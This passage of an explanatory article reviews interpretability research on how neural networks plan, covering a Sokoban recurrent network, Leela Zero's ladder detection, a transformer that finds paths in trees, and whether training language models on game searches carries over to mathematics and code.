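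A repeated step can also weaken over long routes. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. Its final layers only fit boards of that size, so the researchers replaced them with a small substitute to test larger ones. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones because activity faded as the route grew. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25, but stronger multiplication could make the plans chaotic or leave them stuck in a loop. The steps of a textbook search would not weaken with distance, though the search might run out of time on a large board.

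### Ladders in Go

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, was trained more like Leela, because its policy also learned to predict the results of a tree search. Its strongest network is convolutional, with 40 main layers of 256 channels. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines how this network evaluates a *ladder*, a sequence in which every attacking move threatens to capture the defender's stones and every reply only leads to another threat. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them. If another of the defender's stones already stands in the way, the defender escapes, so the attacker has to know what lies at the far end before starting.

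Du made 50 pairs of boards, each showing a ladder with and without a blocking stone. The network gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% when the way was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked. Du then patched parts of the blocked board's internal state into the clear board and measured

(log p after patching − log p clear) / (log p blocked − log p clear)

A result of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it accounted for the whole difference. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers gave 79.9%, which is enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel gave 15.7%.

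Channel 118 seems to encode whether the ladder works rather than its individual moves. Information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction, and Du found that the channel encodes this at about the earliest layer where information from the blocking stone can reach the ladder move. Playing the ladder out to that stone and carrying the result back would have taken about twice as many layers. The network may instead pass a signal along the diagonal from the stone, which would not require it to represent any future move.

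The network has a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run. Du could explain only part of how the verdict forms in the direction studied. A set of 154 layer-channel combinations accounted for about 40% of channel 118's effect, and the test boards contained only the simplest kind of blocker.

A commenter on Du's post described a related weakness. A group of stones dies when it runs out of *liberties*, the empty points next to it. People had found positions in which Leela Zero could not tell that a large group had only one liberty left. The commenter suspected that the network had learned many rules of thumb that nearly always work, instead of a correct way to count liberties.

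### Climbing a tree, one layer at a time

In *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes, a problem small enough to trace in detail. The transformer has six layers, with one attention head in each. Its input lists the tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and its output is the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It could not have memorised the answers, because it had trained on only a small fraction of the possible trees.

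The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer combines each node with its parent and copies the goal to the position where the answer will appear. The second layer looks up the goal's parent, the third looks up that node's parent, and each later layer climbs one more level, so six layers can climb five levels. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each head with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. The network still performed almost perfectly on paths of up to five steps.

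For longer paths, the network starts the same climb from several nodes at once. It stores the partial paths on parts of the input that it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins those that overlap, so a path from A to B and another from B to the goal become a path from A to the goal. Overwriting the stored partial paths had no effect on paths of up to four steps and almost none on paths of five, but a clear effect on longer ones. When the partial paths don't join up, the network falls back on a rule of thumb, favouring a child node that has children of its own.

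This is a real algorithm that works on new trees, and the network learned it without recurrence. The task is much easier than planning in chess, though, because each node has only one parent, so there is only one route up from the goal. Like Leela, the network has to learn each repetition in a separate layer. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that their result does not show that transformers can reason in general.

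A network can get around this limit by writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can find such paths in either direction if it writes one step at a time and uses the steps it has already written as input. The same layer handles every step, much as the Sokoban network reuses its layers from tick to tick.

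### Similar storage, different algorithms

Leela and the DRC both store future actions at the squares those actions concern, but this may be due more to the networks' design than to planning itself. Both keep a list of numbers for each square, which makes the square a convenient place to store information about what will happen there. The tree network has no board, and it stores its partial paths wherever there is room.

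How the plan develops varies much more. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and kernels in four more DRC networks that they trained on Sokoban, so the method is not specific to one training run. But the plans were different when Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food and avoids ghosts. Their preliminary results showed little sign of the long-range plans for the player's movements that they had seen in Sokoban. Instead, they could use probes to predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. These shorter plans often seemed to lead to a nearby goal, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible, and the network revised large parts of them as it went.

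Bush and colleagues describe what the Sokoban network learned as "a domain-specific planning algorithm". Planning from both the boxes and the targets suits Sokoban because both are visible from the start. A chess player seldom knows what the final position will look like, and has an opponent who tries to stop them from reaching the one they want.

Even if two networks had learned the same algorithm, that would not make it portable, because each would have learned it separately, in weights specific to one kind of input and one kind of action. The Sokoban kernels, for example, do not encode how a knight moves. Evidence for a portable procedure has to come from a single network that learns to plan in one domain and then does better in another. Attempts to transfer networks between board games gave mixed results.

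### Does learning to search in games help elsewhere?

Language models are better suited to this test, because games, mathematics and code can all be written as text. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a model that plays four board games to write out a search. The prompt sets the depth of the search and the number of moves to consider in each position. The model then lists promising moves with their values, writes out and evaluates the resulting positions, and uses minimax to carry the results back to the current position. A search three levels deep with four moves per position covers 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 positions. In one chess example, the model's immediate choice is a move to d6, but its written search finds the only winning move, a capture on g6. The model's play improves steadily as the search gets larger.

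This model compares lines of play by their results and uses the same weights at every step. However, it learned this procedure from examples rather than developing it independently. Schultz and colleagues trained it on search trees that ordinary code had built, with evaluations from game engines. They say that the approach is not specific to board games. This is plausible for the training method, which other researchers could apply to other data, but it does not mean that a search learned in chess will work in a new domain without further training.

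*ChessArena* (2025) tests whether chess training affects other skills. After this training, Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as before on most other tests, but it improved on AIME2025 (competition mathematics problems) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

Further experiments mixed chess with other material while keeping the total at about 10,000 examples:

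| Training mix | Mathematics | Code | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and chess | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Mathematics and code | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| All three | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 |

Adding chess to reinforcement learning raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. In the mix of chess, code and mathematics, scores rose even though chess had replaced a third of the code examples. But adding chess could slightly lower scores on AIME2025, a mathematics test on which scores had risen after training on chess alone, perhaps because the mix contained fewer mathematics examples. Training the model to imitate worked chess examples, instead of using reinforcement learning, could also lower its scores on two other programming tests. A general planning skill should have produced a more consistent benefit.

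The largest reported gain comes from *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). The model was trained on text of search traces from games, with the alternatives ordered by value. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. In games with unfamiliar rules, its score for choosing moves rose from 15% to 39.9%, although about a quarter of its moves were still illegal.

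That is good evidence that something learned from game searches is useful in mathematics. It may be the habit of setting out alternatives and comparing their consequences before answering. The paper reports that neither longer reasoning nor legal play was enough on its own, which counts against the simpler explanation that the model only learned to write at greater length. According to the paper, the benefit of transfer depends on whether a model can turn ranked alternatives into decisions.

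These gains appear when the model writes out its reasoning, which lets it reread each step and apply the same weights to the next. They do not show that the model has learned to search across domains within a single forward pass. A closer test for Leela's kind of look-ahead would train a model on game searches, then have it answer unfamiliar planning problems without writing any steps. If it still beat a copy trained on the same games without the searches, researchers could use patching to test whether the same internal components represent future actions in both domains.
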